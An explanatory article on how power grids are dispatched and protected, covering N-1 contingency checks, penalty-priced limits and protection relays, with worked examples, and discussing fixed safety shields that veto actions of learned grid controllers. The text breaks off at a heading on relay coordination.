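# Fixed safety checks over learned power-grid controllers: what protection relays and N-1 dispatch show

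## How a power grid is run and where its automatic checks act

A power grid is a network of generators, high-voltage transmission lines and lower-voltage distribution lines that supplies electricity to homes and businesses. Grid operators use optimisation software to find the cheapest way to meet demand. They also use separate calculations and devices to guard against damage and blackouts. Some of these test in advance whether the grid could survive an equipment failure, while others disconnect equipment when a measurement crosses a limit. This arrangement developed around human operators and conventional software, but researchers have since begun to train neural networks to choose grid actions. One proposal for making these neural networks safe is to keep a similar separation, with a fixed check that can reject the actions they choose.

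### Flows, limits and balance

Alternating current spreads over every available path between generators and consumers, so operators cannot send power down a line of their choosing. More of the current takes the paths with lower impedance, which is a circuit's opposition to alternating current. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), an introduction by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), compares the flow to water running through a network of canals.

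Suppose two lines connect a power station to a city, and line A has half the impedance of line B. When the station sends 900 megawatts (MW), line A carries 600 MW and line B carries 300 MW. If line A goes out of service and the station keeps producing, line B carries all 900 MW almost at once, without a command from anyone.

How much a line can carry depends largely on heat. Its resistance turns some of the electrical energy into heat, in proportion to the square of the current. A hot line stretches and sags, and if it touches a tree, current escapes to the ground in a short circuit, which engineers call a fault. To prevent this, each line has a thermal rating, which can change with the season, and usually an emergency rating for limited periods, such as two or four hours. Line loading is the flow on a line divided by its limit, so a value above 1 means an overload. If lines A and B each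 have a limit of 700 MW, their loadings in the example are 0.86 and 0.43, and losing line A raises the loading on line B to 1.29.

Grids store little of the electricity they carry, so supply has to match demand at every moment. Any mismatch changes the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America. Frequency rises when generators produce more than consumers use and falls when they produce less. Large deviations can damage turbine blades. The heavy spinning parts of conventional power stations slow these changes, and a device called a governor adjusts each turbine's power within a fraction of a second.

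When something goes wrong on a line, a circuit breaker disconnects the line from the rest of the grid. A circuit breaker is a switch that can interrupt a very large current. It usually opens on a signal from a protection relay, a device that measures local electrical quantities and acts when they meet a set condition. Engineers call this automatic disconnection a trip.

### From the optimiser to the generator

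Dispatch is the set of output levels that operators assign to generators. Grid operators in the United States recalculate it every five minutes (Zhao, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2023, *On the Viability of Stochastic Economic Dispatch for Real-Time Energy Market Clearing*). The operators' optimisers treat the forecast as certain, and most cover a single time period.

PJM, which operates the high-voltage grid across a large part of the eastern United States, publishes its procedure in detail. It begins with a state estimator, software that infers the grid's present flows and voltages from imperfect measurements. Because the meters give more readings than the calculation needs, and the physical laws of the circuit relate those readings to one another, the software can correct a bad reading or fill in a missing one. The software produces a new estimate about once a minute.

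The optimiser combines this estimate with the demand forecast, the generators' price offers and the limits on transmission lines. It solves a linear programme to meet forecast demand at the lowest production cost while staying within the transmission limits and keeping enough generation in reserve. PJM's market manual describes these steps, with each run planning for a moment eight to ten minutes ahead (PJM, 2025).

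Generators cannot change output instantly, so the software first works out where each one will be halfway to that moment. It starts from the estimated output P and the previous instruction D, and uses the rates in MW per minute at which the generator can ramp down and up:

halfway output = min(max(D, P − 5 × down rate), P + 5 × up rate)

Suppose a generator is producing 300 MW, can raise or lower its output by 4 MW a minute, and has an outstanding instruction to reach 340 MW. Within five minutes it can reach only 320 MW. The optimiser starts from 320 MW and can set a target anywhere between 300 and 340 MW for the end of the next five minutes. It cannot set a target of 360 MW, even if that would allow a large saving elsewhere on the grid.

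Each run produces several solutions because the dispatchers, who staff the control room, enter different corrections to the demand forecast. They then choose which solution to approve. PJM sends the resulting output levels to the generators' owners, who convert them into control signals for individual machines. PJM (2026) states in its manual for balancing operations that the owners keep physical control of the equipment. The process looks similar in Texas. *Real Time Market Operations* (2025), training material from ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, shows five-minute output levels being sent over an electronic link between control centres.

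Bad input data, a software failure or the sudden loss of a generator can leave dispatchers with no usable solution to approve. When they approve nothing, PJM keeps the last approved dispatch in force until they approve another. This is a fallback action, meaning what operators or machines do when they refuse a proposed action or have none to carry out. It suits a short interruption, but demand and generation keep changing, so the old dispatch fits the grid less well the longer it stays in force.

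Even a solution that arrives on time describes an earlier state of the grid. SEMO, the market operator for the island of Ireland, warns in its *Information Note on Real Time* that the output data behind a schedule can be 10 to 15 minutes out of date, and a generator may have tripped since. In Ireland the optimiser's schedule is only advisory to the control centre, so staff there can allow for what the software missed.

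### From milliseconds to years

A short circuit leaves no time for any of this. The relay receives scaled-down copies of the current and voltage on a line and compares them with its settings. PJM's *Relays* (2025), a course for control-room staff, gives about one cycle, a sixtieth of a second, as the operating time of the primary relays on critical equipment. Backup relays may be slower. The breaker then has to separate its contacts. Stolp's *ECE 3600 Protection* (2023), a set of university lecture notes, gives two cycles for some modern gas-filled breakers. Many relays reconnect the line automatically after about a third of a second, because the bird or branch that caused the fault has often burned away by then. Batteries power the relays and breakers, so both still work when the grid around them loses power.

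T&D World's *PNM Line Fault Cleared in 25 Milliseconds with SEL Tech*, a trade-press account of one manufacturer's relays, reports that after a fault on a line in New Mexico, the relay at one end operated in 1.56 milliseconds and the fault cleared in 24.36 milliseconds. Nearly all of that time was spent opening the breaker rather than deciding to open it. PJM's dispatch interval is about 12,000 times as long as the whole event.

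A relay far from a fault may delay for a set time so that a breaker nearer the fault can open first and fewer customers lose power. Relays that monitor frequency protect the balance of supply and demand across the whole grid by disconnecting blocks of customers as frequency falls through preset levels. PJM requires its member companies to be able to shed 25 to 30 per cent of their peak demand this way, in steps of 5 or 10 per cent.

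The table compares these devices with the slower work of the control room. The software intervals come from PJM, and the 30-minute limit and planning horizons from FERC.

| Activity | Timing | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Relays and breakers | Milliseconds to seconds | Disconnect faulty or endangered equipment |
| Automatic generation control | Every 2 seconds | Corrects small imbalances between supply and demand |
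| State estimator | About every minute | Supplies a consistent picture of present flows |
| Contingency analysis | Every 1 to 2 minutes | Predicts flows after the loss of an element and raises alarms |
| Dispatch | Every 5 minutes | Proposes new output levels for approval |
| Recovery after a loss | Within 30 minutes | Operators make the grid ready to survive another loss |
| Operations planning | A day to a year ahead | Engineers prepare for expected demand and outages |
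| Short-term planning | One to five years ahead | Utilities plan generation and transmission capacity |

Regulation sets a looser minimum than PJM's own practice. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body founded in 1968 in response to the 1965 Northeast blackout, writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids. The standards in force in 2017 required operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, as NERC's *TOP-001-3 R13 and IRO-008-2 R4 Real Time Assessments* (2017) explains.

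### Checking a plan and acting on a measurement

Contingency analysis and relays both protect the grid, but they use different information. A contingency is the sudden loss of a line, transformer, generator or other element. A grid is N-1 secure if it would stay within its limits after losing any one element on a list (N is the number of elements in service). To check this, software models a present or proposed state of the grid, removes one element, calculates where the power would flow, and repeats this for each element on the list.

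The two-line example fails the test. With 900 MW flowing from the power station, both lines are within their limits and every meter reading is normal, but the check predicts a loading of 1.29 on line B if line A fails. The station can send at most 700 MW if either line is to survive the loss of the other, so a more expensive generator inside the city has to supply the remaining 200 MW. The cheapest dispatch that satisfies such limits is called a security-constrained dispatch. The extra money is spent on protection against an event that may not happen that day or even that year.

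The relay on line B takes no part in this decision. It has no input for the dispatch order and no model of what might happen to line A. If the dispatchers approve the full 900 MW, the relay does nothing, because line B is carrying only 300 MW. It acts only if line A fails and the current on line B then meets the condition in its settings. By then it can only open the breaker, which saves the line from damage but cuts the city off from the power station.

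A relay therefore disconnects equipment when a dispatch order, or anything else, causes a breach of a limit, but it does not block the order itself. On a larger network, the lost flow moves to other lines and may overload them too. A cascade is a chain of outages in which each disconnection overloads or destabilises what remains, and a relay can contribute to one even when it works as designed.

US regulators have kept relays out of ordinary operating decisions. In *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010), FERC approved rules for setting relays that respond to the load on a line. These relays must detect faults reliably without limiting how much power a healthy line carries or interfering with operators' efforts to protect the grid. Control-room operators therefore handle moderate overloads, since they can see more of the grid than a relay can and have time to shift generation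 before a line has to be disconnected.

The check on plans has more influence over dispatch than a relay has, but it too lacks an absolute veto. PJM's contingency analysis raises an alarm, and people must then respond. NERC's *Transmission Operations*, a mandatory standard, requires the transmission operator to act directly or instruct others to act. The separation between choosing and checking is real but incomplete, because the optimiser that looks for the cheapest dispatch also applies transmission limits. It uses data from the same control-room system that runs the contingency analysis, so an error in that data could cause errors in both. PJM's account of the optimiser also provides for solutions that violate a transmission constraint.

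### Putting a learned controller in the optimiser's place

The dispatch software described so far follows rules that engineers wrote down. A learned controller gets its decision rule from training. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself towards those that earn a higher score. A neural network trained this way may find useful actions that nobody programmed, but it may also respond badly to situations that were rare or absent in training. Engineers usually cannot predict when that will happen by inspecting the network's internal numbers.

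A veto layer is a fixed, non-learned component that can refuse, replace or undo another controller's action. Malik (2026) tested one in simulation in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. A neural network proposes an action, such as switching a line or changing a generator's output. A fixed program then simulates the grid one step ahead and allows the action only if no line loading exceeds 1. Otherwise it substitutes a more cautious action. This kind of veto layer, which uses a model to separate safe actions from unsafe ones before they take effect, is called a shield. Malik presents the design as a counterpart to existing grid practice, in which operators reason about strategy while protection systems and feasibility checks enforce physical limits.

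A shield is more like the check on plans than like a relay, because it predicts, while a relay measures, but even the match with the check on plans is partial. Malik's basic rule tests whether the proposed action would overload the grid as it stands. The two-line dispatch of 900 MW would pass, with loadings of 0.86 and 0.43, but an N-1 check would reject it. A veto layer can therefore apply its rule correctly and still allow an action that leaves the grid one failure away from an overload, if the rule doesn't cover that danger.

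Power grids offer unusually good evidence on whether, and under what conditions, a simple, separate check makes a flexible optimiser safe to use, because grid operators have used protection relays and N-1 dispatch for decades and have investigated the failures publicly. The optimiser's safety depends heavily on what the check can predict or measure and on how often the check itself fails. The grid also needs a safe alternative when the check blocks an action, because demand keeps changing.

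## Checking a dispatch against the loss of any one element

In the two-line example, all the power from a lost line moved to the other one. On a real network, it spreads over many lines, in a different pattern for each loss. Operators need to predict these patterns quickly, because there are thousands of possible losses and the dispatch changes every five minutes. They can do this with a linear formula. Optimisation software can use the formula to rule out insecure dispatches while searching for the cheapest one, and operators can use it in contingency analysis to test an existing state.

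### The optimisation problem

The security-constrained dispatch problem takes the ordinary search for the cheapest dispatch and adds limits for each possible loss. Write p_g for the output of generator g, c_g for its cost per megawatt-hour (MWh) and f_l for the flow on line l. The software has to

minimise the sum of c_g × p_g over all generators

while meeting these conditions:

- Total generation equals total demand, and each generator stays between its minimum and maximum output.
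- |f_l| ≤ R_l for every line l, where R_l is the line's normal limit.
- |f_l + d_lk × f_k| ≤ E_l for every listed loss of a line k and every remaining line l, where E_l is the emergency limit of line l.

The outage factor d_lk is the share of line k's flow that moves to line l when line k goes out of service. It is negative if the shifted power runs against the positive direction of flow on line l. *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation* (Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi, 2026) uses this form of the problem, with a cost curve for each generator instead of a fixed price.

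*Optimal Load Flow with Steady-State Security* (Alsac and Stott, 1974) extended an existing method for finding the cheapest operating point so that the result would stay within all limits, both with the grid intact and after any listed outage. The limits covered voltages as well as line loads. The linear version above omits voltages, which makes it much faster to solve.

The outage factors come from the DC model, which, despite its name, describes an alternating-current grid. The model ignores losses, holds voltages constant and makes the flow on each line proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its ends. (The voltage angle is how far the alternating voltage at one point runs ahead of or behind the voltage at another.) Because the model is linear, the effects of separate changes add up.

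To find the factors for line k, imagine feeding T extra megawatts into the grid at one end of the line and taking them out at the other. A share s_k of this transfer travels over line k itself and a share s_l travels over line l. The software calculates both shares from the network map and the reactance of each line, which is the main part of a high-voltage line's impedance. Now choose T so that the total flow on line k exactly equals the transfer:

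f_k + s_k × T = T, so T = f_k / (1 − s_k)

Line k then carries the added power from one end to the other and exchanges nothing with the rest of the grid, just as if its breakers were open. The flow on line l has changed by s_l × T, which gives

d_lk = s_l / (1 − s_k)

The matrix formula in *Contingency-Aware Nodal Optimal Power Investments with High Temporal Resolution* (2025) does this calculation for all lines at once. The formula fails when s_k equals 1, because line k is then the only path between its two ends and losing it splits the grid in two. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi leave such losses out of their linear problem, so a complete check needs a separate calculation for them. The factors also depend on which lines are in service, so the software has to recalculate them after operators switch a line.

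### A worked example with three buses

A bus is a point on the grid where lines, generators and consumers connect. Suppose three buses form a triangle, joined by lines of equal reactance. Consumers at bus 3 need 150 MW. Power costs $20 per MWh from a generator at bus 1 and $50 per MWh from one at bus 2. The normal limit is 160 MW on each of lines 1-3 and 2-3, and 80 MW on line 1-2. For now, suppose the emergency limits are the same.

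The cheapest dispatch takes all 150 MW from bus 1 and costs $3,000 an hour. The path through bus 2 has twice the reactance of the direct path to bus 3, so two-thirds of the power takes the direct path. Line 1-3 carries 100 MW and lines 1-2 and 2-3 carry 50 MW each, all well below their limits.

Two-thirds of any transfer from bus 1 to bus 3 flows on line 1-3 and one-third on line 1-2, so the outage factor of line 1-3 on line 1-2 is (1/3) / (1 − 2/3) = 1. If line 1-3 fails, line 1-2 will carry 50 + 1 × 100 = 150 MW, nearly twice its limit.

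With line 1-3 gone, everything bus 1 produces has to pass through line 1-2. A secure dispatch can therefore take at most 80 MW from bus 1, and the other 70 MW must come from bus 2. The cost rises to 80 × $20 + 70 × $50 = $5,100 an hour. Losing either of the other two lines causes no overload, so this is the cheapest dispatch that passes the check.

In the secure dispatch, line 1-2 carries only 3.3 MW, a loading of 0.04, yet its limit accounts for the whole extra cost of $2,100 an hour. Training a controller only on present line loadings would not discourage the cheaper dispatch.

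### Preparing before a loss or correcting after it

The $5,100 dispatch provides preventive security, because the grid would stay within its limits after the loss even if nobody changed the generators' output. *N-1 Security constrained Hosting Capacity Assessment for Ultra Large-scale Data Center* (2026) uses the same approach to calculate how large a data centre a grid can supply, keeping the same generation schedule across all the outages tested.

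Operators can often lower the cost through corrective security, which means adjusting generation after a failure, while the overloaded line is still heating up. Suppose line 1-2 may carry 110 MW for 15 minutes, and the generator at bus 2 can raise its output by 2 MW a minute. Bus 1 can then produce 110 MW and bus 2 40 MW, for $4,200 an hour. If line 1-3 fails, line 1-2 carries 110 MW. Over the next 15 minutes, bus 2 adds 30 MW and bus 1 drops 30 MW, which brings line 1-2 back to 80 MW.

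| Dispatch | Bus 1 | Bus 2 | Cost per hour | Line 1-2 now | Line 1-2 after losing line 1-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 150 MW | 0 MW | $3,000 | 50 MW | 150 MW |
| Corrective | 110 MW | 40 MW | $4,200 | 23 MW | 110 MW, then 80 MW |
| Preventive | 80 MW | 70 MW | $5,100 | 3 MW | 80 MW |

In the corrective version of the optimisation problem, each possible loss has its own second dispatch, which must satisfy the limits after that loss. *Self-Supervised Learning of Parametric Approximation for Security-Constrained DC-OPF* (2026) uses ramp limits to restrict how far this second dispatch may differ from the original. The original dispatch therefore depends on both the temporary line rating and how quickly the generator can change its output. If bus 2 could add only 20 MW in time, bus 1 could produce no more than 100 MW before the loss, and the cost would be $4,500.

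Corrective security saves $900 an hour in the example, but it depends on people and equipment working after the loss. If the instruction never reaches bus 2, line 1-2 stays overloaded until it overheats or someone disconnects it, and then the consumers lose the 110 MW from bus 1. The European Union's guideline on electricity transmission system operation permits temporary overloads after a contingency only if the operator has prepared a remedy and can carry it out within the time the overload rating allows. It also requires operators to consider the risk that a remedy will fail when they choose one.

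### Which losses go on the list

A single fault can disconnect several pieces of equipment, so what counts as "one" loss in N-1 is not always obvious. Two lines that hang from the same towers may fail together, and a fault on a busbar, the heavy conductor that links equipment in a substation, may disconnect everything attached to it. Somebody has to decide which of these events belong on the contingency list.

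European rules divide possible losses into three classes. ACER's *Methodology for coordinating operational security analysis* (2019), issued by the EU's agency for energy regulators, sorts them as follows:

| Class | Examples | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One line, transformer, generating unit or large consumer | Yes, unless the consequences are always acceptable |
| Exceptional | Lines on the same tower, cables in the same trench, a busbar fault | When conditions make it likelier or the consequences would be unacceptable |
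| Out-of-range | Two or more independent lines, transformers or generators | No general requirement |

An exceptional loss can be made more likely by permanent conditions, such as a line's location or design, or by temporary ones, such as bad weather or a known defect in a type of equipment. An operator might therefore plan for the loss of both lines on a row of towers during a storm and remove that event from the list the next morning. When judging exceptional losses by their consequences, operators may also weigh the cost of the remedy against the risk.

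A loss in a neighbouring country can overload a line at home, so the list also has to include equipment abroad. Each operator calculates how strongly outside equipment affects its own lines, using much the same method as for outage factors, and lists the equipment whose effect exceeds a chosen threshold. ACER requires operators to reassess these outside contingencies at least every five years and to assess or include new equipment in the meantime.

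### From the state estimate to the operator's duty

Real-time contingency analysis applies the N-1 test to the state estimator's estimate of the grid and gives the operator a list of the losses that would cause violations. A wrong breaker position in the estimate can make every prediction wrong, because the software then calculates flows for the wrong network. Such failures have contributed to major blackouts.

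ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), guidance from one of the regional bodies that enforce North American standards, describes the assessment as a human judgement based on the output of the state estimator and contingency analysis, along with other information. Operators must still assess the grid when the software fails. NERC gives examples of how they can complete the assessment without contingency analysis, or even after losing the whole control-room system.

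When the assessment finds that a limit has been exceeded, the North American standard TOP-001-6 requires the transmission operator to start its operating plan for dealing with the problem. The standard sets no common deadline for finishing, but it is stricter about interconnection reliability operating limits, NERC's term for limits whose breach could cause instability, a cascade or an uncontrolled split of the grid. Each of these has its own maximum time for which the operator may exceed it, which is at most 30 minutes. If two organisations calculate different limits for the same equipment, the operator must use the more restrictive one.

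The EU guideline requires contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes. A grid moves from its normal state to an alert state if any one listed loss would break a limit after the operator had applied the available remedies, even though all present flows may still be within their limits. The operator must restore N-1 security "as soon as possible" if it might be unable to correct the problem in time after a loss, or if a disturbance could spread to other grids. The guideline sets no deadline in minutes, so in practice the temporary line ratings largely determine the time available.

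European operators need not satisfy N-1 during switching sequences or while they prepare and carry out a remedy. They are also exempt when the consequences of a loss would stay local, unless their country decides otherwise. If state estimation or security analysis is unavailable for more than 30 minutes, the grid counts as being in an emergency state, even if every line is within its limits.

### Limits that the optimiser can pay to break

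Market operators often soften the inequalities in the optimisation problem. A dispatch may then exceed a limit by v megawatts, but doing so adds v times a penalty price to the total cost. If the limits were strict, a single one that no dispatch could satisfy would leave the operator with no solution.

In the three-bus grid, if the generator at bus 2 could produce only 50 MW, no dispatch would both serve the consumers and pass the check. With a penalty of $2,000 per MWh of overload, the software would still return a usable dispatch, though not an N-1 secure one, with 100 MW from bus 1 and 50 MW from bus 2. The predicted overload of 20 MW on line 1-2 would add $40,000 an hour to the cost the software is minimising.

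A penalty can also lead the software to accept an overload it could have avoided. Suppose moving 1 MW of production from a $20 generator to a $50 generator reduces the predicted flow on some line by only 0.01 MW. Each megawatt of relief then costs $3,000 an hour, so with a $2,000 penalty, leaving the overload in place is cheaper.

PJM's default penalties fall on both sides of that figure. Its *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factors* sets $30,000 per MWh for the software that makes the day-ahead dispatch and $2,000 per MWh for most constraints in the real-time market. In the example, the day-ahead software would remove the overload and the real-time software would leave it in place. According to Justia's summary of *Citadel FNGE Ltd. v. FERC* (2023), a US appeals court described the penalty as an upper bound on what PJM will spend to control a constraint.

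Operators can also change the penalties. In January 2026, PJM cut the day-ahead dispatch penalty for exceeding the limits on a list of named lines and transformers from $30,000 to $2,000, because those constraints were making it hard to reach valid solutions (PJM, 2026). The lower penalty for exceeding those limits made the market easier to solve.

*Risk-based penalty price determination procedure for transmission constraint relaxations* notes that dispatchers correct most overloads in the software's solution before the dispatch takes effect, although some do occur on the grid. It criticises the use of one penalty price for every line regardless of the probability of a contingency or the effect on security, and proposes higher prices for riskier lines. Even with better prices, the optimiser can exceed a soft limit whenever the penalty is lower than the cost of staying within it, so a separate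 check has to examine the final dispatch and flag any violation that remains.

### Finishing the check in time

The number of limits grows roughly with the square of the number of lines, because each loss can affect every remaining line. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi count about 23 million limits on a network of 2,000 buses. Almost none of them affect the cheapest dispatch. In their samples across 43 test networks, the median network had five limits that ever determined it, although one network had 279.

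This allows a shortcut. The software solves the problem without the outage limits, tests the result against every loss, adds limits for the worst violations and solves again. On the three-bus grid, the first round gives 150 MW from bus 1, and the test finds the overload on line 1-2. With that limit added, the second round gives the secure dispatch, and the test finds no more violations. The shortcut doesn't weaken the check as long as the last test covers every loss on the list. *Constraint-Driven Deep Learning for N-k Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, 2023) uses a method of this kind as a baseline.

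Removing a single line changes only a small part of the network equations, so the software can update its previous solution instead of starting again. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) does this for each lost line. The result for one loss does not depend on the result for another, so many processors can check different losses at the same time.

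Researchers have tried to save more time by training neural networks to predict which limits will matter in each situation. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi compared such a network with a fixed list of every limit that had mattered in the training data. The neural network saved at most 0.25 milliseconds and produced violations in 4 to 5 per cent of cases. The fixed list missed no relevant limit in 3,000 test cases on two networks. It can include unnecessary limits without changing the cheapest dispatch, whereas omitting a necessary one may make the result insecure. The list did miss relevant limits on a small, densely connected network when the researchers varied which lines were in service, so operators can't assume that an old list still fits a changed grid.

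Neural networks that propose the dispatch directly need the full check even more. *Loop-OPF* (2026) reports that, in tests on a 300-bus network, two earlier learned models proposed secure dispatches in only 1.4 and 15.7 per cent of cases before a repair step.

Real operators have more work because they combine models from several countries and examine many future hours. Under ACER's default timetable for next-day checks, grid operators deliver their models at 18:00. Regional centres merge them by 19:00 and assess security by 20:00. After another round of updated models and checks, the operators and centres agree on the remedies by 22:00.

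At TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, one European security analysis carried out during the day took longer than the time step it was supposed to cover, so part of each result was out of date before it arrived. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that the company built a platform called ReFlow to run large numbers of calculations in parallel, using the open-source grid simulator PowSyBl. TenneT's standard security processes now run at least ten times as fast. The platform reached its first production release in five months, a pace TenneT credits to a modern on-premises computing environment and to software engineers who worked inside the business and knew its security processes.

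### What the check leaves out

N-1 covers independent failures mainly by relying on the time between them. After one loss, operators adjust the grid so that it can survive another. The method fails if the next loss comes before they finish.

Unrelated failures rarely coincide. Suppose two lines each fail once a year on average, and operators need 30 minutes to recover. Both lines would fail within 30 minutes of each other about once in 8,800 years. But if they share towers, and one fault in a hundred disconnects both, operators would lose both lines at once about every 50 years. The danger therefore comes mostly from common causes, including storms, fires, shared substations and faulty protection settings, which is why ACER's exceptional class matters so much.

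Testing every combination would cover these cases, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 single losses, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Giraud trained a neural network to choose dispatches that account for up to three simultaneous line losses. It was up to 173 times as fast as conventional methods, but it could not enforce any of the limits after an outage. Operators who needed security against a particular loss would still have to check for it separately.

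The linear model is also inexact. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a report by Great Britain's grid operator, NESO, finds that the linear model's results are typically within 1 to 2 per cent of the full alternating-current model's, but that errors can reach about 25 per cent. The full model takes 18 times as long to solve on a network of Britain's size. Because of these errors, a line that the linear model places at 0.95 of its limit may be overloaded. The small typical error is little reassurance if the largest errors occur on a stressed grid.

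The linear model does not include voltage. Lines and motors need reactive power, which moves back and forth between electric and magnetic fields without delivering net energy, and voltage drops when the grid is short of it. When a line fails, the remaining lines carry more current and consume more reactive power, so voltage may fall too low even though every line is within its thermal limit.

Even the full model, as ordinarily used, describes only the state the grid would settle into after a loss. *Security-Constrained Operation of IBR-Dominated Power Systems* (She, 2026) calls security in that state static security and distinguishes it from dynamic security, which concerns how the grid gets there. Before the grid reaches an acceptable final state, generators may fall out of step, or frequency may drop so far that relays disconnect customers.

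Frequency offers a simple example. Just after the loss of a generator, frequency falls at a rate of

lost share of generation × normal frequency / (2 × H)

where H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines could supply its rated power. On a 60-hertz grid with H equal to 4 seconds, losing 5 per cent of generation makes frequency fall by 0.375 hertz per second. If solar farms replace half of the spinning machines at the same locations and H drops to 2 seconds, the rate doubles. The line flows are the same in both cases, so a check of line flows gives the same result.

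Operators study dynamic stability separately from the N-1 check, and less often. The EU guideline requires an assessment at least once a year and calls for more frequent studies when stability limits are close to, or stricter than, the limits on flows and voltages. The results can be built into daily scheduling, for example as a limit on how fast frequency may fall. Such methods have become more important because solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect through power electronics, whose response depends on their control settings.

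### N-1 or a measure of risk

N-1 also ignores probability. *Security analysis and optimization* (Stott, Alsac and Monticelli, 1987) defines a secure power system as one with a low probability of blackout or equipment damage. The N-1 rule gives the same protection against an outage expected once a century as against one expected every month. It also does not distinguish a small overload from the start of a national blackout.

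In the three-bus grid, losing line 1-3 under the cheapest dispatch would soon cut off all 150 MW of demand. Suppose the interruption lasts two hours and each undelivered MWh costs consumers $10,000, for a total of $3 million. If the line fails once a year on average, the expected loss is about $340 an hour, far less than the $2,100 an hour that preventive security costs. During a storm that makes failure a hundred times as likely, the expected loss rises to about $34,000 an hour. An operator who based the decision on expected loss would therefore pay for preventive security only during the storm.

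In *Risk-based probabilistic system security assessment* (2026), Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, argues that fixed criteria can miss unlikely events with severe consequences and can also lead operators to overreact, at high cost, to ordinary events with minor consequences. It therefore plans to change its practice by combining uncertainty about generation and demand with the probability of each contingency and a simulation of any cascade that might follow.

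The cascade estimate is the hardest part to trust. If the example included a one-in-a-hundred chance that losing line 1-3 leads to a blackout costing $5 billion, the expected loss would rise to about $6,000 an hour, and preventive security would be worthwhile even in calm weather. If the chance were one in a thousand, the expected loss would be about $900 an hour, and the precaution would again look too expensive. Large cascades are so rare that operators can seldom tell from their records which probability is right.

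An auditor can repeat an N-1 calculation from the contingency list, the grid model and the limits, and get a clear pass or fail, although this doesn't show whether the list was long enough or the line ratings were right. NERC accepts dated computer logs as evidence that an operator carried out its assessments on time. Under a risk-based rule, the auditor would also have to judge the probability of each contingency, and an operator who wanted a cheaper dispatch could argue for lower probabilities.

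European operators are adding risk estimates while keeping the N-1 rule. Their association, ENTSO-E, describes probabilistic assessment as a complement to N-1 (ENTSO-E, 2023) and reports progress in collecting data and testing ways to compute the probabilities (ENTSO-E, 2025). Operators must propose a common method by the end of 2027. This combination suits a check that has to constrain an optimiser designed to cut costs. Operators can use probabilities to justify adding a double line failure to the list of checks before a storm, but they must still test the loss of every single element, however low its estimated risk.

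## Setting relays that trip on measurements alone

An N-1 check can miss a loss that nobody put on the list, or give the wrong result for a line because the grid model is wrong. A relay in service uses neither the list nor the model. It responds to the current and voltage at its own location, whatever caused them. But engineers choose its settings in advance by calculating how the grid would behave during a fault, and those settings then stay in place for months or years while the grid changes.

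### From the sensing transformer to the breaker

Suppose a tree falls on a line carrying 800 amperes (A) and the current jumps to 8,000 A. A current transformer with a ratio of 200 to 1 reduces this to 40 A, which engineers can safely bring into a control building. A voltage transformer scales down the voltage in the same way. If the scaled-down current and voltage meet the condition in the relay's settings, the relay closes a contact, and current flows from the substation battery through the breaker's trip coil. The coil, an electromagnet, releases a latch, and springs or high-pressure air force the breaker's contacts apart. Stolp notes that breakers store enough mechanical energy to open and close several times while the substation has no power.

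None of this passes through the dispatch software or the control room, but the separation is incomplete, as the table shows for a typical substation.

| Part | What is separate from dispatch | What the two may share |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Wires bring measurements straight to the relay | The same transformers may supply the control room's meters |
| Power supply | A local battery | The battery may also power the equipment that carries operators' commands |
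| Logic | Fixed settings, with no input for prices or schedules | A digital relay may also report measurements and pass on switching commands |
| Authority to act | The relay can open the breaker without approval | Operators use the same breaker |

A faulty current transformer could therefore give both a relay and the state estimator wrong readings. Newer designs may increase the amount of shared equipment. *Design and Performance Assessment of a Virtualized IED for Digital Substations* (2025) describes overcurrent, distance and voltage protection running as software in a virtualised environment, where one computer can host functions that once ran on separate devices. Other designs replace individual wires with messages on an Ethernet network. According to *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026), a NERC working group is drafting a reference on how owners should design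 and maintain such systems.

### Overcurrent relays

The simplest relay measures only current. Engineers choose a pickup current, above which the relay either trips immediately or starts a timer. A short circuit raises the current all the way back to the power station, so the current may exceed the pickup of several relays at the same time, although only the one nearest the fault should trip.

One remedy is to give each relay a different pickup current, since a fault further from the source usually draws less. Schneider Electric's *Overcurrent Protection for Phase and Earthfaults*, a textbook chapter, shows how this can fail on a 200-metre cable. A relay set to trip at 8,800 A would in theory protect the whole cable, but faults a few metres either side of the next breaker differ in current by only about 0.1 per cent. When the source is weaker, even a fault close to the relay draws no more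 than 6,800 A, so the relay protects none of the cable.

Another remedy is to give each relay a longer delay than the next one down the line. This works at any current above pickup, but the faults nearest the source, which are the most severe, then last the longest.

An inverse-time relay combines the two methods by tripping faster as the current rises. For the standard-inverse curve of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the time in seconds is

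t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I / Is)^0.02 − 1)

where I is the measured current, Is the pickup current and TMS the time multiplier setting, which stretches or shrinks the whole curve. With a TMS of 0.1, the relay trips in 7.3 seconds at 1.1 times pickup, 1.0 second at twice pickup and 0.43 seconds at five times pickup.

If the current varies, the relay adds up the fractions of the required time completed at each level. After 0.2 seconds at five times pickup, it has completed 47 per cent of the 0.43 seconds required at that current. If the current then falls to twice pickup, the remaining 53 per cent takes 0.53 seconds. *Generic Overcurrent Relay Model for the Western Electricity Coordinating Council* (2013), a specification from the council, which coordinates reliability across western North America, describes this calculation. If the current falls below pickup, the total returns to zero, either at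 once or gradually.

An overcurrent relay can take a long time to trip when the current is just above its pickup setting. WECC reports that several took between 35 seconds and three and a half minutes to trip in the 2011 Southwest blackout, while its members' grid stability simulations seldom ran beyond 30 seconds.

### Coordinating a relay with its backup

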